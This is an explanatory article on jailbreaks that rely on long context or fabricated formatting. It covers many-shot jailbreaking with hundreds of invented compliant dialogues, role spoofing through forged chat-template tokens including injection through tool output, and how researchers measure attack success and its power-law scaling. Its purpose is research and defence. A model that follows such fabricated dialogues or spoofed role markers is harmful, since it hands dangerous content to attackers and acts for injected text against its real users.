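# Jailbreaks that use long context or fabricated formatting, and their detection by form

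## What is a jailbreak, and how does a chat model tell who is speaking?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI chat model to produce something it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In some jailbreaks, the attacker disguises the request by rephrasing it, wrapping it in a story or translating it into a language the model saw little of in training. In others, the attacker leaves the request alone and changes the text around it. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a real request. In role spoofing, the attacker imitates the marks that separate one speaker from another. An attacker can also format a request like a configuration or policy file. Developers try to detect such prompts by their length, repetition or forged marks, without having to judge what the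 prompts ask for.

Shape can matter this much because of the way a chat model receives a conversation.

### One stream of tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public rulebook for the models behind ChatGPT, defines a token as an atomic unit of text or other data, such as a word or part of a word. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. According to *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a 2024 post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay. It has since grown about 250-fold. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for all four current Claude models, including the small and cheap Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI's documentation for *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000. Anthropic's help page *How large is the context window on paid Claude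 plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages.

The context window has to hold everything the model works with, including the developer's instructions, earlier messages, any documents and, by Anthropic's count, the model's own output and reasoning. When windows were small, developers saved space with methods such as replacing earlier material with a summary or keeping documents in a separate database. Google Cloud's *Long context* describes these methods and now recommends putting all the tokens into the window as the default starting point. This is convenient, but it means the model reads more text from strangers, and a window that large has room for hundreds of invented dialogues.

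A chat model has no separate input for each speaker. Developers first train a "base" model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it (train it further) on text formatted as conversations. Hugging Face, whose software many developers use to run open models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that all models of this type continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they have been trained for chat.

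### How a template turns a conversation into that stream

An application stores a conversation with a chatbot as a list of messages, each with a label for the speaker and a text. In an example from Hugging Face, a system message tells the chatbot to talk like a pirate, a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, and the assistant answers that the number is none, because helicopters are not food. Before the model can answer, the software has to turn the list into a single stream using a chat template, a fixed layout that comes with the model. The template puts a marker before and after each message, and the opening marker shows whether the system, the user or the assistant is speaking. In the example, the stream contains the pirate instruction and the helicopter question, and it ends with the marker that opens the assistant's message. The model continues from there, and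 since an assistant's message has just begun, the most likely continuation is an answer. Without that last marker, the model may go on writing the user's question. The finished answer is added to the stream, and if the user asks something else, the model processes the whole stream again with the new question at the end.

The markers have no built-in meaning. A model responds to a marker because that marker appeared at every message boundary in its conversation training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were fine-tuned from the same base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong set.

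Most current templates mark boundaries with special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for this purpose. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that only the template should be able to insert these tokens. If a user types the characters that a special token stands for, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) should split them into several ordinary tokens. Whether it does depends on the server. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines a twelve-character marker from the open model Qwen3, which the tokenizer can encode as one reserved token or six ordinary ones. Both encodings look identical in every log. The paper reports that vLLM, a common program for serving models, passes such a string to the model as the reserved token even when it arrives in a tool's output.

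Where the safeguard holds, a model should easily be able to tell who is speaking by finding the most recent special token and reading the role name that follows it. Edelman and colleagues note that a transformer (the standard design of language model) with just two layers could do this. But training doesn't force a model to learn that rule. In ordinary conversations, short instructions come from users and blocks of structured data come from tools, so a model that guesses the speaker from style, or from anything that resembles a boundary, gets almost the same answers. The two methods give clearly different answers only when somebody writes a prompt to exploit the difference.

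### Roles, and which of them outrank others

The labels on messages are called roles, and OpenAI distinguishes five. System messages come from OpenAI itself, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it, though developers also use the user role as a catch-all for data they want to supply. Assistant messages are the model's own output, and tool messages are the output of programs the model has called, such as a web search. The application, not the model, sets the role. Hugging Face lists only system, user and assistant as the common roles, and uses "system" for any directive on how the model should act, whoever wrote it.

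The instruction hierarchy determines which roles take priority when their instructions conflict. OpenAI ranks system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. OpenAI issued a reorganised rulebook on 29 October 2026, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

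### Refusal training and in-context learning

Chat models refuse some requests because developers train them to. Roughly, the developers collect harmful requests, pair them with refusals, and adjust the model until refusing becomes the likely continuation. This training lowers the probability that the model will give a harmful answer, but mostly leaves the knowledge needed for one in place. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, on 50 undisguised harmful requests, with 100 answers sampled for each. A strict automated judge found at least one successful answer for half of the requests. Llama 2-7B is far weaker than current models and some of its answers were incoherent, so the 50% figure is weak evidence about today's systems. More generally, a single refusal doesn't show that a model will refuse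 the same request next time.

In-context learning also shifts these probabilities. A model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). Suppose a prompt contains six restaurant reviews, with the word "kettle" after each favourable one and "lamp" after each unfavourable one, and then a seventh review with nothing after it. A capable model will add the correct word, although nobody has told it what the words mean, and it won't retain the code in the next conversation. Each labelled review is a "shot". People often use this ability to get a model to follow a house style or a filing scheme. Many-shot jailbreaking uses it with hundreds of shots, which are invented dialogues in which an assistant never refuses. The dialogues needn't contain any orders, so a rule about whose orders come first doesn't obviously cover them.

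### Where the attacker stands

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are easy to confuse, and some attacks are both. In a plain jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants something the model should refuse to everybody. In a prompt injection, instructions are hidden in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user, who is usually the victim. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an email with a line telling the AI agent that handles the inbox to wire money to some account. Sending money may be a proper task for that agent, but here the request didn't come from its user. They therefore measure how often a model carries out each task when its real user requests it, and judge their injections against that figure. If a model also refuses to explain bomb-making to its own user, its refusal of an injected request for the same thing doesn't show that it recognized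 the injection.

What an attacker can do with the form of a prompt depends on which part of the stream the attacker controls. Somebody typing into a chat application controls the text of the user messages and nothing else, because the application adds the markers and its own instructions. Somebody with access to a programming interface may control the whole conversation. OpenAI lets developers send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. This has ordinary uses, for instance restoring a saved chat, but it also means that an invented history can arrive with genuine markers around it. (Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer controls the template and the tokenizer as well.)

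In theory, the weakest attacker controls only a document that an agent will read, and doesn't need an account with the AI company. Zhan and colleagues define this position strictly. Their attacker chooses the characters of one tool result and cannot change the system prompt, the user's task, the tool descriptions or the server's settings. Edelman and colleagues make similar assumptions, with the attack arriving through a website or an email. They let the attacker insert any text unfiltered, which they acknowledge is more permissive than the usual test.

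### How researchers count successes

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as having worked. The judge is nearly always a program, since human experts are slow and expensive, and the unit that researchers count varies. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) divides the number of jailbroken conversations by the number of all conversations. Nguyen and colleagues instead write down a common version that counts requests: a request is a success if any of up to K answers to it passes the judge. The number of tries then does much of the work. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

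1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1%, one try gives 1% and 90 tries give about 60%, although the attack itself is no better.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this mistake in a well-known 2023 comparison. A method that only varied the model's sampling settings had scored 89%, against 31% for GCG, an attack that searches for an effective string of characters to add to a request. But the first method had 392 tries at each request, while GCG had one. Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 50 answers to each of 160 unmodified requests from Llama 2-7B at a high randomness setting and reached 83%. Another group had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, but the two groups used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

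Judges can disagree widely about whether a jailbreak succeeded. The simplest ones search an answer for stock refusal phrases and count it as a success if they find none. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into four languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and tested three models. Phrase matching counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). For the same attack, a language model that graded whether the answers were specific and convincing counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of one model's final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help.

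Better judges still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges with human labels. On a set of 330 answers without outright refusals, the judge from JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the answers it marked as successful jailbreaks were successes according to those labels. The best of the six, JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores each, wrongly marked 3.9% of the failed attacks as successful.

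Using one judge throughout doesn't remove the problem. If a is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it mistakes for successes, then the rate a study can expect to report is

t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models with the same true success rate, 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge errs in different directions, it measures 60% for one model and 46% for the other, so the second looks safer when it isn't. Test sets also distort the rates. In one published set of 160 "harmful" requests, they found questions about using adult dating apps, and only one of the ten requests under political activities clearly broke the company policy it was meant to break. Success rates from different papers therefore can't be compared directly. Rates are most informative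 within a single study that keeps the requests, the judge and the number of tries fixed, and even there the judge may err more on one attack than on another.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flags. (The judge's false positives are a different error, since they concern answers and inflate the attack's score.) The detection rate is only meaningful alongside this figure, because a program that flags every prompt catches every attack. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would flag 10,000 of them.

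The last measure, negative log-likelihood, needs no judge. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives P, the probability of the whole answer after a given prompt. The negative log-likelihood is −log P, so it is low for likely answers and high for unlikely ones. With natural logarithms, an answer with a probability of 50% scores about 0.7 and one with a probability of 0.1% scores about 6.9. Researchers use it to see whether a prompt is making a harmful answer more likely while the success rate is still zero. It requires access to the model's probabilities and covers only the exact wording the researchers chose to score.

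A prompt has a form, which is its length, layout, repetition and markers, and a request, which is what it asks the model to do. The two can vary separately. Someone can ask for a dangerous recipe in one plain sentence, and a company can paste in hundreds of customer-service transcripts, with the speakers marked, to ask which complaints are most common. Refusal training focuses mainly on the request. Attacks that use long context or fabricated formatting keep the request and change the form, and a form-based detector flags the form regardless of the request. The detector's usefulness depends on how closely form and request are correlated, both in the attacks people actually send and in other prompts.

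## How do hundreds of fabricated dialogues change what a model does?

By 2023, researchers had found that placing a few invented examples of compliance before a harmful request could sometimes get a chat model to comply. Most context windows were then too small to fit hundreds of examples. Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic published the first full account of the longer attack in April 2024, after privately briefing other AI companies.

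### The experiment

Anil's team used an internal model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse to write thousands of harmful questions with compliant answers. They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, added the real request at the end, and sent everything to the target model in a single call. The basic version needs API access, so it didn't work through ChatGPT or Claude.ai.

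To measure success rates, the team built one long prompt for each test request and removed dialogues from the front to make the shorter versions. Because the 8-dialogue and 128-dialogue prompts end with the same request, a difference between their success rates comes from the extra dialogues, not from an easier question. The paper gives no error bars, so small differences between its figures mean little.

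The malicious-use test used requests that break AI companies' usage policies, sorted into four categories. Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, judged the answers after seeing about a dozen labelled examples and matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 answers. The personality test asked yes/no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy. In the insult test, the assistant in the fabricated dialogues answered harmless questions with abuse, and the attack succeeded if the model insulted its user.

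Claude 2.0 was also the main target. The table gives the percentage of malicious requests that it answered harmfully.

| Invented dialogues | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
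| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The paper reports that the attack never works with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. "Consistently" slightly overstates the results for malicious requests, because even after 205 shots Claude 2.0 gave no harmful answer to between 27% and 61% of requests, depending on the category. The attack came closer to total success in the other two tests. With more than 128 shots, Claude 2.0 gave the malign answer to nearly every personality question. It insulted users more than half the time after only about 8 shots, and more than 90% of the time after 256. So the number of shots an attacker needs depends heavily on how strongly the model already resists the behaviour.

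The longest malicious-use prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens long, or roughly 340 tokens per dialogue. The success rate hadn't plateaued by then, although it had nearly stopped rising for the discriminatory category. At the same length per dialogue, a million-token window has room for about 2,900 dialogues.

The attack also worked on models other than Claude. The team tested the psychopathy questions on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and on two open models, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. About 128 shots were enough to get all of them to adopt the behaviour.

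A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. On Claude 2.0, 128-shot prompts succeeded 31% of the time. HarmBench's developers had reported 2% for the best earlier attack they tried on that model through its public interface. The two results were scored by different judges, but when the judges disagreed, the one used for the 31% figure was usually stricter, so the gap is probably real. When the team combined many-shot prompts with other known jailbreaks, the success rate rose to about 40%.

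### The power law

Success rates say little about the top rows of the table, where nearly every entry is close to zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers. On every test it fell along the same kind of curve:

mean of −log P = C × n^(−a) + K

Here n is the number of invented dialogues, and P is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer after reading them. The mean runs over many requests. The other three symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the data:

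- C sets the height of the curve. If K is zero, C is simply the negative log-likelihood after one dialogue, and safety training that makes a harmful answer less likely raises it.
- a sets how fast the curve falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the first term by 2^(−a), so a larger a means that the model picks up the pattern from fewer examples. If a were zero, the examples would have no effect.
- K is a floor. If K is above zero, no number of dialogues can push the curve below it, and the typical probability can't rise above e^(−K).

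This relationship is a power law. If K is zero and we ignore the averaging, taking logarithms of both sides gives log(−log P) = log C − a × log n, which is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. The paper therefore calls C the intercept and a the slope or exponent.

Negative log-likelihood can show a change that sampling misses. Suppose extra dialogues raise the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in 10,000. Somebody who samples 100 answers before and 100 after will almost certainly count zero successes both times, but the negative log-likelihood falls from 13.8 to 9.2. A developer can therefore fit the curve to prompts too short to work and estimate how long a prompt would have to be to succeed.

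The negative log-likelihood measures the probability of one exact wording. For a yes/no question, the answer is a single word, so this probability is close to the success rate. A harmful answer to a malicious request may run to several paragraphs and could be worded in countless other ways. At 64 dialogues, the negative log-likelihood on those requests was still in the hundreds (400 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10^174), yet Claude 2.0 answered about a third of them harmfully in three of the four categories. For long answers, the law therefore describes how quickly the attack becomes more effective, but not its success rate.

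### What it would take to flatten the curve

An invented example shows why the difference between C and a matters to a defender. Let C = 5, a = 0.3 and K = 0, values that suit a short answer such as yes or no. After one dialogue, the negative log-likelihood is 5, which gives a probability of e^(−5), or about 0.7%. After 32 dialogues, the negative log-likelihood is 5 × 32^(−0.3), or about 1.77, which gives 17%. After 256, it is about 0.95, which gives 39%.

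Suppose the developer trains the model harder and doubles C to 10. After one dialogue, the probability drops from 0.7% to about 0.005%, and anyone who tests the model with plain requests or short prompts will see a large improvement. But the attacker can get back to 39% by using 256 × 2^(1/0.3), or about 2,580, dialogues, about ten times as many as before.

If the developer instead leaves C at 5 and halves a to 0.15, the model is no safer than the original against a single dialogue. But to reach 39%, the attacker now needs 65,536 dialogues (256 squared).

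| Dialogues (illustrative) | C = 5, a = 0.3 | C = 10, a = 0.3 | C = 5, a = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| 32 | 17% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| 256 | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| 2,580 | 62% | 39% | 21% |

At 340 tokens each, 2,580 dialogues take up about 880,000 tokens, which fits into a million-token window. The 65,536 dialogues would need some 22 million tokens. Raising C multiplies the length needed for a successful attack by a constant factor, so it helps only until windows grow by the same factor. Lowering a or raising K gives protection that survives longer windows. In Anil's experiments, ordinary safety training and training aimed at this attack both raised C but kept a roughly the same.

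The example also shows diminishing returns. In the first column, the odds of a harmful answer rise about 30-fold over the first 32 dialogues but only about threefold over the next 224. Further dialogues stop helping the attacker only if K is above zero.

### The same curve on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues suspected that many-shot jailbreaking is just in-context learning applied to bad behaviour. To test this, they gave the base model underlying Claude 2.0 worked examples from six harmless question sets, covering topics such as logic puzzles, trivia and common sense. The negative log-likelihood of the right answer also fell along power laws as the number of examples grew.

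If the same mechanism lets a model learn from both fabricated dialogues and harmless examples, developers can't remove it without damaging ordinary uses, such as teaching a model a house style or filing scheme. The matching power-law curves are only moderate evidence of a shared mechanism, though, because quite different processes can produce power laws.

The paper includes a toy model of how a power law could arise. It assumes that a single component inside the language model averages summaries of the examples, and that everything afterwards depends on the examples only through this average. The variance of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of examples, n, grows. Because the rest of the language model responds nonlinearly to the average, this noise shifts the expected success rate by an amount also proportional to 1/n. The success rate therefore approaches its limit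 as a power law with an exponent of 1. The toy model gives this exponent for every task and model size, whereas the measured exponents differed, so it shows only that averaging could be responsible. The paper leaves tests of the idea to later work.

More direct evidence comes from the internal activations of two small open models. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed between 1 and 16 harmful examples in front of fixed harmful requests. They recorded the activations at the last token and plotted them on a two-dimensional map, fitted beforehand on separate harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the requests fell among the harmful prompts, and the models refused. With 2, 4 and 8 examples, the requests moved progressively closer to the harmless prompts, and with 16 they fell among them.

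Chen and colleagues interpret this drift as temporary fine-tuning, in which reading N harmful examples moves the model's activations roughly as training on them would. Their derivation is a first-order approximation (it drops all but the largest term and assumes that the implied training steps are small), so it supports a weaker claim than "equivalent to fine-tuning." They also fitted the map on isolated prompts, so some of the movement could come from the length of the text before the request rather than its harmful content. Other researchers have proposed rival explanations of this kind.

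### Larger models learned the pattern faster

Anil and colleagues attacked models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning, and fitted a power law to each one's results. Larger models tended to have larger exponents, so they needed fewer dialogues to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. In-context learning would explain this, because larger models are usually better at it. Anthropic called the result particularly concerning because the largest models are potentially the most harmful.

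An appendix to the paper somewhat weakens the finding that larger models learn faster in context. The team fitted a joint law to an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, on two harmless benchmarks, one on common misconceptions and one on school mathematics. On these, model size changed only the floor of the curve, not the exponent. The joint law didn't fit the psychopathy questions. The safest reading is that larger models learn faster in context on some tasks, including at least some harmful ones.

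The comparison also holds the training recipe roughly fixed, so it doesn't show that a large model from 2025 is easier to attack than a small one from 2023. Later results mostly suggest that the newer model is harder to attack.

### Examples on other topics worked only when they were diverse

An attacker who wants dangerous information usually doesn't have it, and so can't write examples that contain it. This would seriously limit the attack if the examples had to match the request. Anil and colleagues tested whether they do by keeping the requests in the deceptive category and changing the topic of the examples. The attack failed when every example came from the discriminatory category, but when the examples came from all the categories except the deceptive one, it worked about as well as with matching examples.

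Anil and colleagues repeated the second test with each of the other categories as the target. For most, the attack was somewhat less successful than with matching examples, but its success still rose steadily as the number of dialogues grew. The natural interpretation is that narrow examples teach the model to make an exception for one kind of question, while varied examples teach it never to refuse. They suggest that a long and varied enough prompt might work as a universal jailbreak, although they didn't build one.

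*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) puts the effects of the number, share and diversity of examples into one framework. It treats a model as a mixture of a safe mode and a harmful mode. Safety training sets the starting log-odds, log(λ/(1 − λ)), in favour of the safe mode. Each harmful example in the prompt adds evidence for the harmful mode and each harmless one reduces it, so for a prompt of fixed size the attack gets stronger as the share of harmful examples rises.

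If every example added equal evidence, the log-odds would rise linearly, and the probability of a harmful answer would go from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over a fairly small number of examples. The measured power laws are much more gradual. In the illustrative calculation above, the first 32 dialogues add an average of about 0.11 each to the log-odds, and the next 224 add about 0.005 each. So for the framework to match the data, later examples must count for much less than early ones. That would make sense if many of them repeat what the model has already learned, and it would also explain why a varied set is more effective.

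### Results on newer models

All of Anil's target models date from 2023. The attack has kept working on small open models released since then, though unevenly. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran many-shot prompts on 80 HarmBench requests as a comparison for their own attack, and also reported how often the requests succeeded without the fabricated dialogues.

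| Model | Bare request | Many-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7% | 22.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 12.5% |

The dialogues roughly doubled the success rate on Llama and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, made no real difference on Qwen, and lowered the rate well below that of no attack on Mistral. In their own experiments with harmless filler text, Shah and colleagues found that a long prompt made Mistral refuse less often but also made it worse at carrying out the request. The dialogues may have had a similar effect. A long attack can fail on a weak model because the model can no longer follow the attacker's request.

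Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did better. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, neither of which had been trained against this attack. On a standard set of misuse requests, many-shot prompts succeeded less than 5% of the time. When the researchers put the same requests into the past tense, the rate reached 25%, and letting the models reason for longer didn't appear to help. They attributed this to ambiguity, since it is often unclear whether answering a reworded question breaks the policy.

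The next experiments used mathematics to remove the ambiguity. The model had to solve a problem while ignoring a marked stretch of the prompt, which the attacker filled with examples in which the answer was always 42, always one more than the correct answer, or always seven times the correct answer. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The "seven times" version also failed when the model reasoned very little, apparently because the model couldn't work out the pattern it was supposed to copy, so the attack's success rate rose before it fell.

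These mathematical tasks suggest that a model with time to check its instructions can resist the examples' influence. That resistance depends on the model using the time. With little reasoning, 64 examples were enough to compromise o1-preview and o1-mini. The tasks don't involve refusal, so they don't show that reasoning keeps a model from giving out dangerous information.

The most recent rates come from Chen and colleagues, who tested many-shot prompts in 2026 while developing a defence. With 32 shots on HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded 10.2% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 shots, the rates were 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on the Chinese open model DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.1 8B was far more vulnerable, with a success rate of up to 63.5%.

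A 10% rate at 32 dialogues is not a large improvement on the 2023 models. Claude 2.0 averaged 10.5% at that length across the four categories in Anil's table, practically the same as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the requests and the judge were different. The results with more dialogues are better evidence of progress. Claude 2.0 averaged 59% at 205 dialogues, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were still at 11% or 12% at 256. Chen and colleagues report that the rates on these two models did rise with the number of dialogues, but slowly.

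These figures have some problems. The paper's main results list 39.5% for Qwen2.5 7B at 32 shots, but in its experiment on prompt length, the same model starts at 22.0% and reaches 39.5% only as the number of shots rises. Llama's 63.5% likewise appears under 32 shots in one place and 64 in another. The 32-shot figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have the same problem. Chen and colleagues also don't give the success rate of the bare requests on these models, so it is unclear how much of the 10% the dialogues caused.

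Many-shot prompts were also among the weaker attacks they tried. Crescendo, which steers a conversation towards a harmful request over several turns, succeeded on 46% of the HarmBench requests with GPT-4o and 57% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking may depend on the number of tries, since Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two other jailbreaks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. But the gap of 36 to 46 percentage points is large enough that an attacker facing these models would probably not choose many-shot prompts first.

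None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or the current Claude models, whose million-token windows leave the most room for the attack. They also don't establish why the newer models they did test resist the attack better. Developers may have raised C so far that 256 shots are too few, in which case a few thousand might succeed. They may have lowered a or raised K, so that longer prompts would gain little. Or the service may filter or alter suspicious prompts before the model sees them, as Anthropic reported doing in 2024. Success rates at a few prompt lengths can't distinguish these explanations. Log-probabilities could, but Chen and colleagues had no access to them for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

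## Do the examples matter, or only the length of the prompt?

A many-shot prompt shows an assistant complying hundreds of times, and it is also much longer than a bare request. Anil's team made its shorter prompts by removing dialogues, so the number of examples and the number of tokens always rose together. We therefore can't tell from most of the team's results whether the examples or the length weakened the model.

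Researchers have offered three explanations. The pattern explanation is that the model infers from the examples that the assistant in this conversation answers harmful requests, and continues in the same way. The length explanation is that safety behaviour weakens in long prompts whatever they contain. The fine-tuning explanation is that reading the examples shifts the model's internal activations much as training on them would, until the conversation ends. The pattern and fine-tuning explanations are compatible, since temporary fine-tuning could be how a model picks up the pattern. Only the length explanation makes the content irrelevant, so it can be tested by changing the content and keeping the length.

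### Harmful and harmless examples have different effects

In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) mixed invented dialogues in which the assistant helps with a harmful request and dialogues in which it helps with an ordinary one. They put 4 to 128 of these dialogues before each of 1,404 harmful requests and tested four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20B. They counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so their compliance rates include some useless answers.

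With the total number of dialogues fixed, Llama, OLMo and Gemma generally complied more as the share of harmful dialogues rose. If these models had learned only that the assistant complies, harmless dialogues would have helped the attacker just as much. GPT-OSS resisted nearly all the prompts, and the mix made little difference.

Dai and Patel then kept the number of harmful dialogues fixed at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones in front of them, which lengthened the prompt but left the harmful dialogues right before the request. If length alone weakened refusals, compliance should have risen, but it fell on Llama and Gemma, didn't change significantly on OLMo, and rose slightly on GPT-OSS. If their fitted regression uses natural logarithms, it implies that adding 31 harmless dialogues roughly halves the odds of compliance on Gemma and Llama and raises them by about 12% on GPT-OSS. Dai and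 Patel suggest that harmless dialogues reinforce the model's role as a helpful and harmless assistant.

They also rearranged a fixed set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless dialogues. Moving the harmful ones from the beginning to the end raised compliance by about 35 percentage points on Gemma, 19 on Llama and 13 on OLMo, although the length and content stayed the same. They cut every dialogue to 2,000 characters, so at four characters per token, 128 dialogues fill at most about 64,000 tokens. The experiment could have missed an effect that appears only in longer prompts.

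Training also changes how harmless examples affect a model. Dai and Patel tested OLMo at three stages of training. After its first round of training on conversations, harmless dialogues made it more likely to answer harmful requests. The effect disappeared after preference optimisation, in which developers train a model to favour the better of two answers.

*Attention Slipping* (2025) provides further evidence that content matters. It replaced random parts of attack prompts, including many-shot prompts, with a placeholder token, which kept the length about the same. Attacks succeeded less often as the placeholder covered more of the prompt. The newest attacks of this family are also short. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) describes a method that needs only about ten examples, and attributes its strength to framing rather than volume. *Involuntary In-Context Learning*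 (2026), which introduced the method and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, concludes that safety training has hardened leading models against a handful of plain harmful examples, but not against examples that recast the request as a different kind of task. In one of its experiments, the success rate ranged from 6% to 76% depending on the order of the examples.

The pattern explanation also has to account for the attack's diminishing returns. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats examples as evidence about which behaviour the context calls for, and discounts that evidence as it accumulates. The model's belief then follows an S-shaped curve in N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α sets the discount. The attention scores in *PANDAS* (2025) are consistent with this. These scores measure how much each part of a prompt draws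 on the others. As the number of examples grew, each example drew more on the earlier ones, but the increase levelled off at around 24.

Weaker support comes from the finding that one success can lead to others. In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) attacked 15 models from 2023 and 2024 with one harmful question, then asked unrelated ones in a second round. In that round, the models answered an average of 9% to 12% of the benchmark's questions that they hadn't answered in the first. But the second round contained ten times as many questions, drawn from the same set of 320, so many of them were asked several times, which probably explains some of the gain.

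### Meaningless text can work too

The best evidence for the length explanation comes from *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The study tested six main models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. It used 50 harmful requests that models had refused when asked directly. Each prompt began with an instruction, continued with filler and ended with the request. The filler was harmful dialogues, ordinary dialogues, a mixture, essays by the programmer Paul Graham, or lorem ipsum (mock-Latin placeholder text).

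On Llama 3.1 70B, the length of the prompt mattered more than the number of examples. When the harmful dialogues filled all 128,000 tokens, the attack succeeded 88% of the time with 128 long dialogues, 85% with 512 medium ones and 80% with 2,048 short ones. With only 128 medium dialogues, which filled a quarter of that space, it succeeded 4% of the time.

They then changed the filler. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded at full length.

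| Filler | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 36 | 7 |
| Harmful dialogues | 0 | 0 | 85 | 87 | 14 | 4 |
| Ordinary dialogues | 2 | 2 | 33 | 71 | 4 | 3 |
| Mock-Latin dialogues | 5 | 4 | 76 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Essays | 9 | 0 | 15 | 68 | 16 | 9 |
| Mock-Latin prose | 7 | 5 | 95 | 18 | 27 | 7 |

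The table supports only part of Kim and colleagues' conclusion that context length is the main factor and content hardly matters. Harmful content isn't necessary, since mock Latin worked better than harmful dialogues on Llama 3.1 70B. But on four of the six models, no filler raised the success rate by more than one or two requests out of 50, and on Qwen2.5 14B every filler lowered it. On the other two models, prompts of the same length succeeded between 10% and 95% of the time, depending on the filler.

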